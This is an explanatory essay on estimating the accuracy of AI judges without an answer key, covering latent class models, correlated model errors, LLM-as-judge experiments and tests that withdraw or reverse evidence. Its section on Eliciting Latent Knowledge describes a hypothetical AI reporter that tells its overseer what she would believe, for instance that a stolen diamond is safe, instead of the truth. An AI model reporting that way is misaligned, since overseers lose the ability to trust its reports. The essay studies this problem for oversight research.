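In their model, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) describe in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, every case has a true category that nobody observes, and each judge has a probability of giving each answer for each true category. The computer starts with a rough guess at the true categories, such as the majority's answers, and uses it to estimate how often each judge is wrong. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

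The crucial assumption is that the judges make *independent errors*. This means that, once the right answer is fixed, one judge's mistake doesn't make another judge more or less likely to make it too. Such judges still agree more often than chance if they are any good, because they are all responding to the same truth, so their agreement is informative about their accuracy.

A simple case shows how to extract it. Suppose a laboratory asks models to compare pairs of research plans and say which plan in each pair is better. The first plan is better in half of the pairs, and each model is right equally often whichever plan is better. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, they agree at this rate:

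a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

This becomes simpler on a scale where a perfect judge scores 1, a coin toss scores 0 and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. Let u = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each judge, and c = 2 × agreement rate − 1 for each pair of judges. Then:

c₁₂ = u₁ × u₂

With only two judges, there is one equation and two unknowns. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it also fits 98% and 75%. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes the same point about doctors: two observers are too few for estimating error rates, but three independent ones are enough. With three judges, there is an equation for each of the three pairs. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third removes the other judges' accuracies:

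u₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the first and second models agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so u₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If u₁ is 0.8, the first model is right 90% of the time. The other equations then give u₂ = 0.6 and u₃ = 0.4, or accuracies of 80% and 70%, so the laboratory has graded all three models without knowing which plan was better in any pair.

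But −0.8 squared is also 0.64, and that solution gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. So three models that usually pick the worse plan can agree with one another exactly as often as three that usually pick the better one.

Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) addresses the same ambiguity in medicine. It shows that two tests are enough if doctors give both to two groups of people with different rates of the disease. Each group yields three independent numbers: the shares who test positive on both tests, on only the first, and on only the second. That makes six numbers for six unknowns, which are the share of each group that has the disease and each test's rates of false positives and missed cases. The calculation assumes that a test's error rates are the same in both groups.

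Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with results for 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the standard Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the newer Tine test 3.1%. In the sanatorium study, bacterial cultures had proved tuberculosis in 362 patients, and the two tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. The estimates were therefore very good, at least for missed cases. (Patients who all have tuberculosis can't reveal how often a test gives a false positive.)

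Their equations also had a mirror-image solution, in which the tests were usually wrong. They ruled it out by assuming that a standard test must have some practical value. That assumption is reasonable for a test that doctors have used for decades. It is less safe for questions on which most people's intuitions mislead them, because judges who share those intuitions may do worse than a coin toss.

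### Three worlds with the same answers

Assuming that the judges' errors are independent is a bigger assumption. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Three language models reading the same research plan work in more similar ways, so their errors are less likely to be independent.

Suppose the plans vary in length, and the longer plan in a pair is no more likely to be the better one. Length is then a *surface cue*, a feature that judges can react to instead of quality. The first model picks the longer plan in 90% of pairs, the second in 80% and the third in 70%, and their choices are otherwise unrelated. Each therefore picks the better plan half the time. But the earlier calculation also works with "longer" in place of "better", so the models again agree with one another on 74%, 66% and 62% of pairs.

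Out of 1,000 pairs, one would expect all three models to agree on 510. The first would be the odd one out on 110, the second on 150 and the third on 230. This full breakdown of their answers is also the same in all three of the following worlds.

| What the models do | Accuracy of models 1, 2 and 3 | Right verdicts among the 510 unanimous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Usually pick the better plan | 90%, 80%, 70% | 504 |
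| Usually pick the worse plan | 10%, 20%, 30% | 6 |
| Usually pick the longer plan, when length is unrelated to quality | 50%, 50%, 50% | 255 |

A unanimous verdict is almost certain to be right in the first world but no more reliable than a coin toss in the third. Someone who has only the models' answers cannot tell which of the three worlds they are in. Comparing a million pairs instead of a thousand would not help, because all three would still produce the same answers in the same proportions.

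The formula measures how closely the judges follow whatever they have in common. The result is their accuracy if they all follow the truth, but it is how strongly they favour long plans if they all follow length. Many cases fall in between. For example, if the judges follow length and the longer plan is better in 75% of pairs, the same record would mean that they are right 70%, 65% and 60% of the time. The formula would still rank them correctly, but it would overstate their accuracy.

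The formula's estimates are especially misleading for a good judge in the third world. If the laboratory added a fourth model that ignored length and always picked the better plan, that model would agree with each of the other three on half of the pairs. Each c would then be 0, and the formula would put the model's accuracy at 50%. An operator who weighted the judges by these estimates would ignore the only accurate one.

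A partial test is possible with four or more judges, because they produce more numbers than the statistical model has unknowns. The operator can then check whether a single common influence accounts for all of the judges' agreement. If it doesn't, their errors are not independent. But their agreement would also pass this test if the only common influence were length rather than truth.

### The warning from medical statistics

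Medical tests also share errors. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, discuss several ways this happens with schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. People with light infections pass few eggs, so tests are more likely to miss their infections. Symptoms such as pain on urination can instead come from a sexually transmitted infection, which may well cause other such symptoms in the same patient.

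Statisticians responded by building models that allow for shared errors, which require an assumption about which tests err together and how strongly. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong assumption can bias the estimates of accuracy and of how common the disease is. They also showed that, with few tests, models with different assumptions may fit the same results too similarly for the usual measures of fit to distinguish them. According to Koukounari and colleagues, telling the models apart is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer, and few studies have that many.

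Fitting several models and trusting a result that they all support does not reliably solve this problem. Koukounari and colleagues simulated studies of 250 people, 8% of whom had the disease, with five imperfect tests whose errors were linked. Different models gave similar estimates, but the estimates could be badly wrong. In two of these simulated studies, even the model that allowed for the right kind of link gave estimates of 12.3% and 37.5% for the share with the disease, instead of 8%. The models gave similar estimates because they were all fitted to the same misleading test results, which is much the same reason that judges can agree on a mistake.

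A larger study does not fix the errors of a model that wrongly assumes independence. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, ran simulations based on four tests for another parasitic disease. In one set, going from 2,000 patients to 5,000 nearly halved the average error of models that allowed for the right links between tests, but made almost no difference to models that assumed independence. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for three independent tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

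The estimates still have value. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating one imperfect test as always right. An operator does the latter when they use a single model's verdicts as the answer key.

Knowing how the tests work also helps. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests are likely to err together, for instance because they measure the same substance in the blood. This is harder for language models. Users may know that two models learned from much of the same text, but not which mistakes both picked up from it, so researchers have to measure shared errors on questions with known answers.

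The usual remedy in medicine is to find out the truth for some of the cases. The National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports that with even a small percentage of such cases, the estimates do not depend much on what the statistician assumes about shared errors. Koukounari and colleagues found that checking 20% of the people in their simulations improved the estimates drastically, but in the smaller studies a test's estimated ability to detect the disease could still be off by up to 10 percentage points.

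The three worlds show why a few checks can be so informative. Suppose the laboratory picks ten of the 510 unanimous verdicts at random and carries out both plans in each pair. If the models recognise better plans, there is an 89% chance that all ten verdicts turn out right. If they merely favour long plans, the chance is about one in a thousand. Ten results can therefore distinguish between these two possibilities, which a million more opinions could not. But the checks would be expensive and would provide little evidence about kinds of plan that were not in the draw. For questions like the one about the intensive-care bed, such checks are not possible.

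### Weighting language models as judges

Researchers now use relatives of these methods to combine the verdicts of many language models. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, had models judge which of two chatbots had given the better answer. Their method gives each chatbot i a quality score sᵢ and each judge k a number γₖ. The probability that judge k prefers chatbot i to chatbot j is:

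1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The judge's choices are nearly random when γₖ is close to 0, but when γₖ is large, even a small difference in quality nearly always decides the choice. Fitting the scores and the values of γ together to all the verdicts gives erratic judges little influence.

Weighting the judges can work well. Xu and colleagues used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and checked their ranking against one they derived from human votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.970 when all the judges counted equally and 0.996 when they were weighted.

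But the method still assumes that judges make independent errors, and Xu and colleagues leave shared biases among similar judges to future work. They also warn against reading γ "as a measure of objective correctness", because it shows only how sharply a judge responds to the ranking that the method itself produced. The reverse ranking would fit the judgements equally well, since reversing the sign of every score and every γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researchers exclude this solution by requiring γ to be positive.

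*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar formula. It tends to give less weight to judges that contradict themselves, for instance by preferring one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A consistent judge can therefore gain influence even when most others disagree with it, which is an advantage over a simple vote. On a collection of news summaries, the method's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.505, compared with 0.494 without the weights.

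This would not help the laboratory's fourth model, because a judge that always picks the longer plan never contradicts itself either. Qian and colleagues write that if most judges are consistent but share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the bias may survive in the final ranking. They add that nobody can tell such a majority from a correct minority without knowing the right answers.

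Both groups used human opinion to show that their weights were an improvement. The people who voted or gave ratings were not among the judges, so their opinions can catch mistakes that only language models make, but are unlikely to reveal a preference for long answers if people share it.

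## How well AI models grade without an answer key

Researchers can test how well an AI judge grades without an answer key by having it grade answers to questions they already know the answers to, then comparing its verdicts with the key it wasn't shown. The same test shows how often two judges make the same mistake, which researchers can't tell from the verdicts alone. This evidence comes only from questions that somebody can settle, so a judge may do worse on questions that nobody can settle.

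### Taking the key away

Han, Zhou and Yuan ran this experiment in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), using questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon ones. Some questions asked for the median efficiency of a type of cell, and others asked how many studies met some condition. They computed the right answers from records of 45,441 experimental devices. Six systems each answered 755 questions. All six used the language model Qwen3-14B but looked things up in different ways. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were right.

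Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, then graded the answers under three conditions: with the answer key, with the passages and database results that the systems had looked up, and with only the question and the answer.

| Judge | Extra information | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
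| Claude Opus 5.5 | Looked-up material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

With the key, Opus mostly just had to compare two answers. Without it, Opus still judged 84.9% of the answers correctly, but a judge that rejected every answer would have been right about 79.6% of them. Only about 62% of the answers that Opus accepted were right.

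Much of this is probably due to a lack of information rather than poor judgement. Nobody can tell from a few sentences whether the median efficiency across hundreds of papers is 16% or 18%, and eight passages from those papers hardly help. When the question was about a trend over several years or a comparison of two materials, Opus without the answer key did little better than chance and had to judge by whether the answer sounded plausible.

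A model is better placed to grade an answer if it can work out the correct one itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Six models answered the questions, and analysts marked the 1,200 answers using a human-written key. The researchers then had models grade the same answers, and analysed each judge's grades separately for the questions it had itself got right and those it had got wrong.

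GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, measured by kappa, was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on those it had not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.62 and 0.21. Yi 1.5 34B, a weaker model, was about equally poor on both. When GPT-4o had the human-written key, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose to 0.67. When it had its own wrong answer as the key, kappa was only 0.24.

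Current models can answer far more questions than these older ones. But every judge has some questions it can't answer, and its average score can hide how badly it grades answers to them. GPT-4o's overall kappa of 0.48 did not show this problem. It is also hard to tell whether a judge could answer a question that nobody has answered yet.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, ran similar tests in three languages. Without an answer key, their judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a key reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human annotations suggested that the reversals were mostly improvements. Judges that rate answers on a scale are similarly lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models and reports that their ratings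 bunched near the top because most answers look good in isolation.

An answer key helps with some kinds of question but not all. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) was 0.919 with a key, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. But a good summary of an article can take many forms. When the judge had one such summary as its key, it seemed to mark more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was within the noise under one of the two scoring methods. A key for the question of which research plan to fund might cause the same problem, because a judge could penalise good arguments that the key left out.

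### Why a fixed correction fails

If a judge were always too generous by the same amount, an operator could simply adjust its scores. Let t be the true share of right answers, w the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge will report this share as right:

R = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)w

An operator who knows w and r can solve this for the true share:

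t = (R − w) / (1 − r − w)

Correcting a grader's figure with w and r can make it less accurate, because these error rates depend on which system wrote the answers. One of the six systems in the solar-cell study could query the database of devices directly. Without the key, Opus judged 66.4% of this system's answers to be right, but the true figure was 52.6%. Correcting the 66.4% with Opus's error rates over all the answers (11.1% and 30.7%) gives 95%, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

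The correction fails because Opus was generally too strict with right answers but very lenient with the database system's wrong ones. It accepted 46.6% of them, compared with 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched the text of papers. The database system's wrong answers could be hard to spot because some were correct calculations of the wrong thing, such as a mean where the question asked for a median. When Opus could also see the queries, it caught some of these mistakes but still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers.

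The small judges had a different weakness. Of the six systems, both gave the top rank to one that looked nothing up and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and make a judge look accurate. With the looked-up material, Opus judged 20.8% of all answers to be right, close to the true 20.4%, even though it had rejected a third of the right answers and accepted about as many wrong ones. To correct a judge's scores, an operator needs to know its error rates on that kind of answer, and measuring them requires an answer key.

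### How much an agreed answer is worth

The more mistakes a second judge shares with the first, the less it helps to add one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models came from different companies. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

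Suppose two judges each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on a third of those. If they instead find the same questions hard, they might both be wrong on 12% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, even though each is still right 80% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
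|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 98% | 91% |

When two judges don't share errors, an answer they agree on is wrong about once in 49 times, compared with about once in 11 when they do. The judges with shared errors also agree more often, on 79% of questions instead of 65%, so someone who looked only at the agreement rate would prefer the pair whose agreed answers are more often wrong.

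Agreement is even weaker evidence when there are only two options, as when a laboratory chooses between two battery plans, because two judges who are both wrong must give the same answer. With the same accuracies, an agreed answer is right 94% of the time if the judges' errors are independent, and 86% of the time if both are wrong at once on 12% of questions.

Shared errors also affect how models grade each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what is expected from their accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This may be because a judge often fails to notice mistakes it shares. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, so the problem may grow as judges improve.

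### Judges built differently

An operator might try to avoid shared errors by choosing a judge with a different design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with ordinary language models. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning, while ordinary language models can reason at length before answering. Both kinds of judge graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

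Three ordinary language models also judged the items on which Jev had made its 84 most confident mistakes on graded scales, and 96.0% of their verdicts contained the same mistake. If the errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 50.3%, given how often each model made that kind of mistake elsewhere. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

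Some of these "mistakes" may be defensible. Of the 72 items that Jev got confidently wrong and that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed among themselves on 62. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the models' instructions did not mention. The Decider is also not entirely separate from the three language models it was compared with, because its developers' training code used labels from a close relative of one of them. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell these explanations apart.

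Combining the two kinds of judge helped little. The researchers calculated the accuracy of using Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and a language model's verdict otherwise. Even when they chose the confidence threshold with hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

### A jury of models

Models can also solve a problem themselves instead of grading somebody else's answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different developers each solved a problem once, without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer became the group's answer. On 500 competition math problems, all four models agreed 85% of the time, and the answers they all agreed on were right 99.5% of the time.

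The jury was also good at choosing among existing solutions. Liu had one model write twelve solutions to each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The jury picked a correct solution for 56.7% of the problems, which was every problem where at least one of the twelve was correct. A single model scoring the candidates did so for 30.0%.

Juries work well when there are many ways to be wrong, because jurors who are wrong tend to give different answers and the right answer gets the most votes. They fail when every juror makes the same mistake, and no method that relies on agreement can detect such errors. Liu calls the share of questions with these errors the *shared-error floor*. It was 0.4% on the 500 mathematics problems, 3.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question. On a set of olympiad problems it was 4.0%,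 higher than on GPQA, although Liu describes the floor as near zero in mathematics.

When all the models in Liu's jury gave the same answer to a GPQA question, that answer was right only 76.9% of the time. This figure rests on few cases, since the jury was unanimous on only about 26 of the test's 198 questions and wrong on six of those. The jury's majority answer was right on only 36.9% of the whole test, which is surprisingly low for such capable models, so the exact numbers may be peculiar to Liu's set-up. The unanimous errors occurred because the models all applied the same convention where it did not fit, for instance by giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

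Liu gives a formula for the floor. Let M be the number of models, a their average accuracy, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. Let s be the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the floor is:

sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

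Multiplying the fractions gives the chance that all the models are wrong, and sᴹ is the chance that they all give the tempting answer when they are all wrong. The two judges with shared errors in the earlier example have a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, so k = 1. The fractions are 0.2 and 0.6, and their product is the 12% of questions that both judges get wrong. The judges give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, so s² = 0.6.

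A correlation of 0.5 between models' errors is realistic. Liu measured 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between models of different sizes in one family, and 0.68 between repeated attempts by a single model. Using a model from another developer therefore makes errors less alike, but still far from independent.

By the same formula, adding two more judges of the same kind would raise the accuracy of a unanimous answer from 91% to about 96%. All four judges would be right on 64% of questions and wrong on 7.0%, and they would give the same wrong answer on 2.5%. Because the judges share errors, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 26 times, compared with about once in 7,000 if their errors were independent.

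### What it means for experts to be independent

The jurors never saw one another's answers, so in one sense they were completely independent. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence. Experts can decide *autonomously*, meaning that none of them accepts a claim merely because another does. They can also have *different perspectives*, bringing different skills and background knowledge to the question. Wright remarks that ten identical experts deciding autonomously would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times.

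An operator can make language models autonomous just by running them separately, but giving them different perspectives is harder. The jurors who all chose the textbook unit had probably learned it from similar textbooks, and even Jev, with its unusual design, did not make different mistakes.

Autonomy is also different from statistical independence. Wright imagines two experts, Iris and Jill. Jill explains why a rival hypothesis cannot be true, using facts Iris already knew but had not put together. If Iris thinks the argument through and is convinced, her verdict depends statistically on Jill's, but she has still made up her own mind. The two may well be more reliable than if they had never spoken.

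The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that, other things being equal, a claim is more likely to be true when the experts who agree on it are more autonomous. He treated autonomy as statistical independence between the experts' verdicts, and assumed that a more dependent group is no more likely to agree on a claim when the claim is true. But dependent experts agree more often overall, so this assumption places all of their extra agreement on false claims. Wright points out that one could just as well assume that both groups are equally likely to agree on false claims, and by the same algebra the dependent group's agreement would then be better evidence. Showing that independence helps therefore requires some account of how the experts reason or err.

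In the example of the two judges, each judge is 80% accurate whether or not they share errors. When they share errors, both are right on 72% of questions instead of 64%, and both are wrong on 12% instead of 4%. Both shares rise by eight percentage points, but that triples the joint errors and increases the joint successes by only an eighth. For judges of a given accuracy, sharing errors therefore makes agreement less trustworthy. This does not mean that judges should never confer, because conferring may make them more accurate.

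Wright argues that independence helps because a group with more critical viewpoints is more likely to include someone who sees what is wrong with a false claim, and so is less likely to accept it. But this requires at least one member who can see the error, and a fifth model that learned the same convention as the other four could not see it either.

### More agreement without better verdicts

When judges disagree, an operator may suspect that the grading rules are unclear and rewrite them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting the rules brings the judges closer to human experts or only closer to one another. They set out their hypotheses and tests in a written protocol before collecting the verdicts, but did not file it with an outside registry.

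Han and Kim used five models as judges, three of them Claude models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to grade news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot replies. They divided the grading rules into separate clauses and counted how often the judges disagreed about each one on a sample. A language model then rewrote the most disputed clauses without seeing any human ratings. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

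The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of judges and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses barely changed it, so the judges' disagreements had correctly shown which clauses they read differently.

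But the judges' scores did not move detectably closer to those of three human experts. The rank correlation with the experts' average changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement or a small decline is possible. For the medical conversations and chatbot replies, the rewriting did not raise alpha enough to meet the researchers' criterion.

Suppose a rule asks for a "relevant" summary. Some judges might take this to mean that the summary covers the main event, and others that it leaves out trivia. If the rule is rewritten to specify one reading, the judges will agree more. But the experts may have meant the other reading, and the models' disagreement doesn't show which one they meant. Han and Kim suggest using such disagreements to find unclear rules, and a few human ratings to decide how to fix them.

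In a test before the main experiment, two of the judges made the same obvious mistake. Under one medical rule, a reply fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. The researchers wrote a reply containing only such questions, and both judges passed it. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply should fail but then marked the rule as met, apparently because of the rule's negative wording.

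The experts' ratings of the summaries are opinions, so the experts are not necessarily right when they and the models disagree about how relevant a summary is. But the experiment does show that an operator can make AI judges agree more with one another without bringing their ratings any closer to those of the people whose standards they are supposed to apply.

### When the key is wrong

Every kappa in these experiments is calculated as if the answer key were correct, but keys also contain mistakes. MT-Bench, the public collection for testing graders that Corrada-Emmanuel used, comes with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers for mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer uses the right formula but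 makes a sign error, so it gives the area as 0 instead of 3 and concludes that there is no triangle.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested AI judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. The judges' scores became unreliable when the reference answer contradicted what they had learned in training.

As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty answer keys account for a growing share of their apparent ones. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports on experts' re-examination of answers to six physics tests. Flaws in the tests explained 63% of the apparent errors audited, and the automatic graders had made further mistakes. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong contained a genuine physics error. After the researchers fixed the flawed questions,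 scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as high as 94%. An audit that starts with the answers marked wrong will miss any error that a model and the key share.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can correct its examiners. It contains 50 theoretical physics problems from specialists who had solved them but never published the solutions, so no model could have memorised the answers. A world expert would typically need up to a day for each problem. Grading was automatic and considered only the final answer. Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially solved nearly 90% of the problems.

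When the researchers then showed Astra the human solutions to some of the problems it had apparently got wrong, it maintained that the humans were mistaken. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that several of the physicists rechecked their calculations and found small errors. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

These disputes could be settled because each problem had a definite answer and the physicists could go through the calculation again. Anyone who can follow the working can see an algebraic slip, like the time-zone mistake in Weber's data, whichever answer they favoured beforehand. Astra's insistence did not settle the disputes, since a model can insist just as firmly on a wrong answer. The physicists' admissions are more convincing because they had some reason to defend their own solutions.

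In other physics disputes, there is nothing comparable to recheck. Huxiu notes that observing quantum effects in gravity would take machines far beyond present technology, so an AI model could produce a consistent theory of quantum gravity that nobody can test. Physicists could check its mathematics for errors, but finding none would not show that the theory describes the world.

In the intensive-care bed case, the ethics committee could recheck its facts and find it had a patient's age wrong, but it would have no comparable way to check whether being younger should count for more than arriving first.

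## Telling competence from imitation in a fluent answer

A grader without an answer key can still read the reasons a model gives. Good reasons may reflect competence in the subject, but a model can also produce them by imitating good answers, which usually contain them.

*Competence* means giving the right answer for the reasons that make it right, so that the answer changes when the facts or the evidence change. *Imitation* means giving an answer that resembles the usual competent or approved ones, regardless of the evidence in the case. Suppose the laboratory's two battery plans each come with test results, and a model recommends the plan whose cells lasted longer and describes the results correctly. The model may have chosen the plan because of those results, or it may have chosen it because papers about that chemistry tend to be enthusiastic, and then mentioned the results because good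 reports mention results. The director could swap the two sets of results and ask again. A competent judge would at least reconsider, while an imitator would recommend the same plan and justify it some other way.

Imitators are often right, because most cases resemble earlier ones. They go wrong when a case is unusual in a way that matters, and a question that nobody has been able to settle may well be unusual.

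### The honest reporter and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment about this problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but she can't follow the complicated sequences of actions that the system considers. For each sequence, the system predicts what the camera will show afterwards, and it then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

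Some sequences would produce a good video by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the system must have worked out that this would happen. The owner wants to ask it whether the diamond is really there, so she trains an extra part of the system, the *reporter*, which answers questions using the calculations behind the prediction.

The owner needs correct answers to train the reporter, and she has them only for simple situations where she can tell what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would get all of these right. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", puts the system's own picture of the vault into human terms. If the system tracks what is at every point in space, for example, this reporter locates the diamond and says whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* instead works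 out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

Training favours whichever reporter earns better marks, and the honest reporter and the human simulator earn the same marks because they agree on every question the owner can check. They differ only when the video would fool her. If a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture on the camera, the honest reporter answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The owner's mistakes would lead training to favour the human simulator, because whenever she marks a wrong answer as right, it gains a mark for repeating her mistake and the honest reporter loses one.

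Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the honest reporter, since the system has already worked out what is going on and only needs to translate it. But they wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected this one because it might produce the human simulator instead. Their story shows that a model can correctly answer every question people can check and still make systematic errors on the rest. It does not show how common such errors are.

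The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions. One proposal, described in its *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of situations in which the camera shows the same thing, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the trainer could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by getting both answers wrong. A trainer who knew which diamond was stolen could prevent this, but she could then check the answers in those cases directly.

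### Why a single run cannot settle it

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that watching a model work is not enough to recognise competence, at least for AI agents that analyse data. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, writing code, running it on the data and reading the output before deciding what to do next. The grader sees a complete record of these steps, the agent's final answer and the answer key.

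Any such record could have come from an agent that would change its answer if the data changed, or from one that would take the same steps on these data but keep its answer if the data changed. Only the first agent's answer depends on the evidence. No grader, however expert, can tell from the record alone which kind of agent produced it, so the grader must give both the same mark.

It is easy to read too much into this short proof. It assumes that the agent looked at the relevant data. If the record shows that the agent never opened the file containing it, the answer can't have come from the data. A record may still be useful evidence, since careful analysis may be more common among agents that use what they find. The proof also doesn't cover a grader who can examine the model's internal calculations.

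Changing the data and running the agents again would distinguish those two, but not every pair. Two agents could match on both the original and the changed data and still differ on a third version that nobody tried. Passing such tests can be strong evidence that an agent is competent, but no finite number of them can prove it.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li ran such tests on 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a collection based on published biology studies. The studies measured how active each gene was in large numbers of individual cells. For every question, the researchers chose in advance a statistic that shows which answer the data support. They then made three new versions of the data:

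- In the *intact* version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed some labels, so the data still supported the original answer.
- In the *withdrawn* version, they removed or evened out the evidence, for instance by deleting a gene, so the data no longer settled the question.
- In the *reversed* version, they made the data support a different option, for instance by swapping the measurements of two genes.

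The researchers recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each change had worked. They also removed other clues from the files, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from a file name hidden in a compressed file. The agents had no web access and started afresh on each version. The researchers also asked the agents the questions without giving them any data.

One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PAX7 and the correct answer, PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing but still chose it, as "the only option left", and received full marks. When they instead swapped the measurements of PECAM1 and PAX7, the data supported PAX7, but Opus again answered PECAM1.

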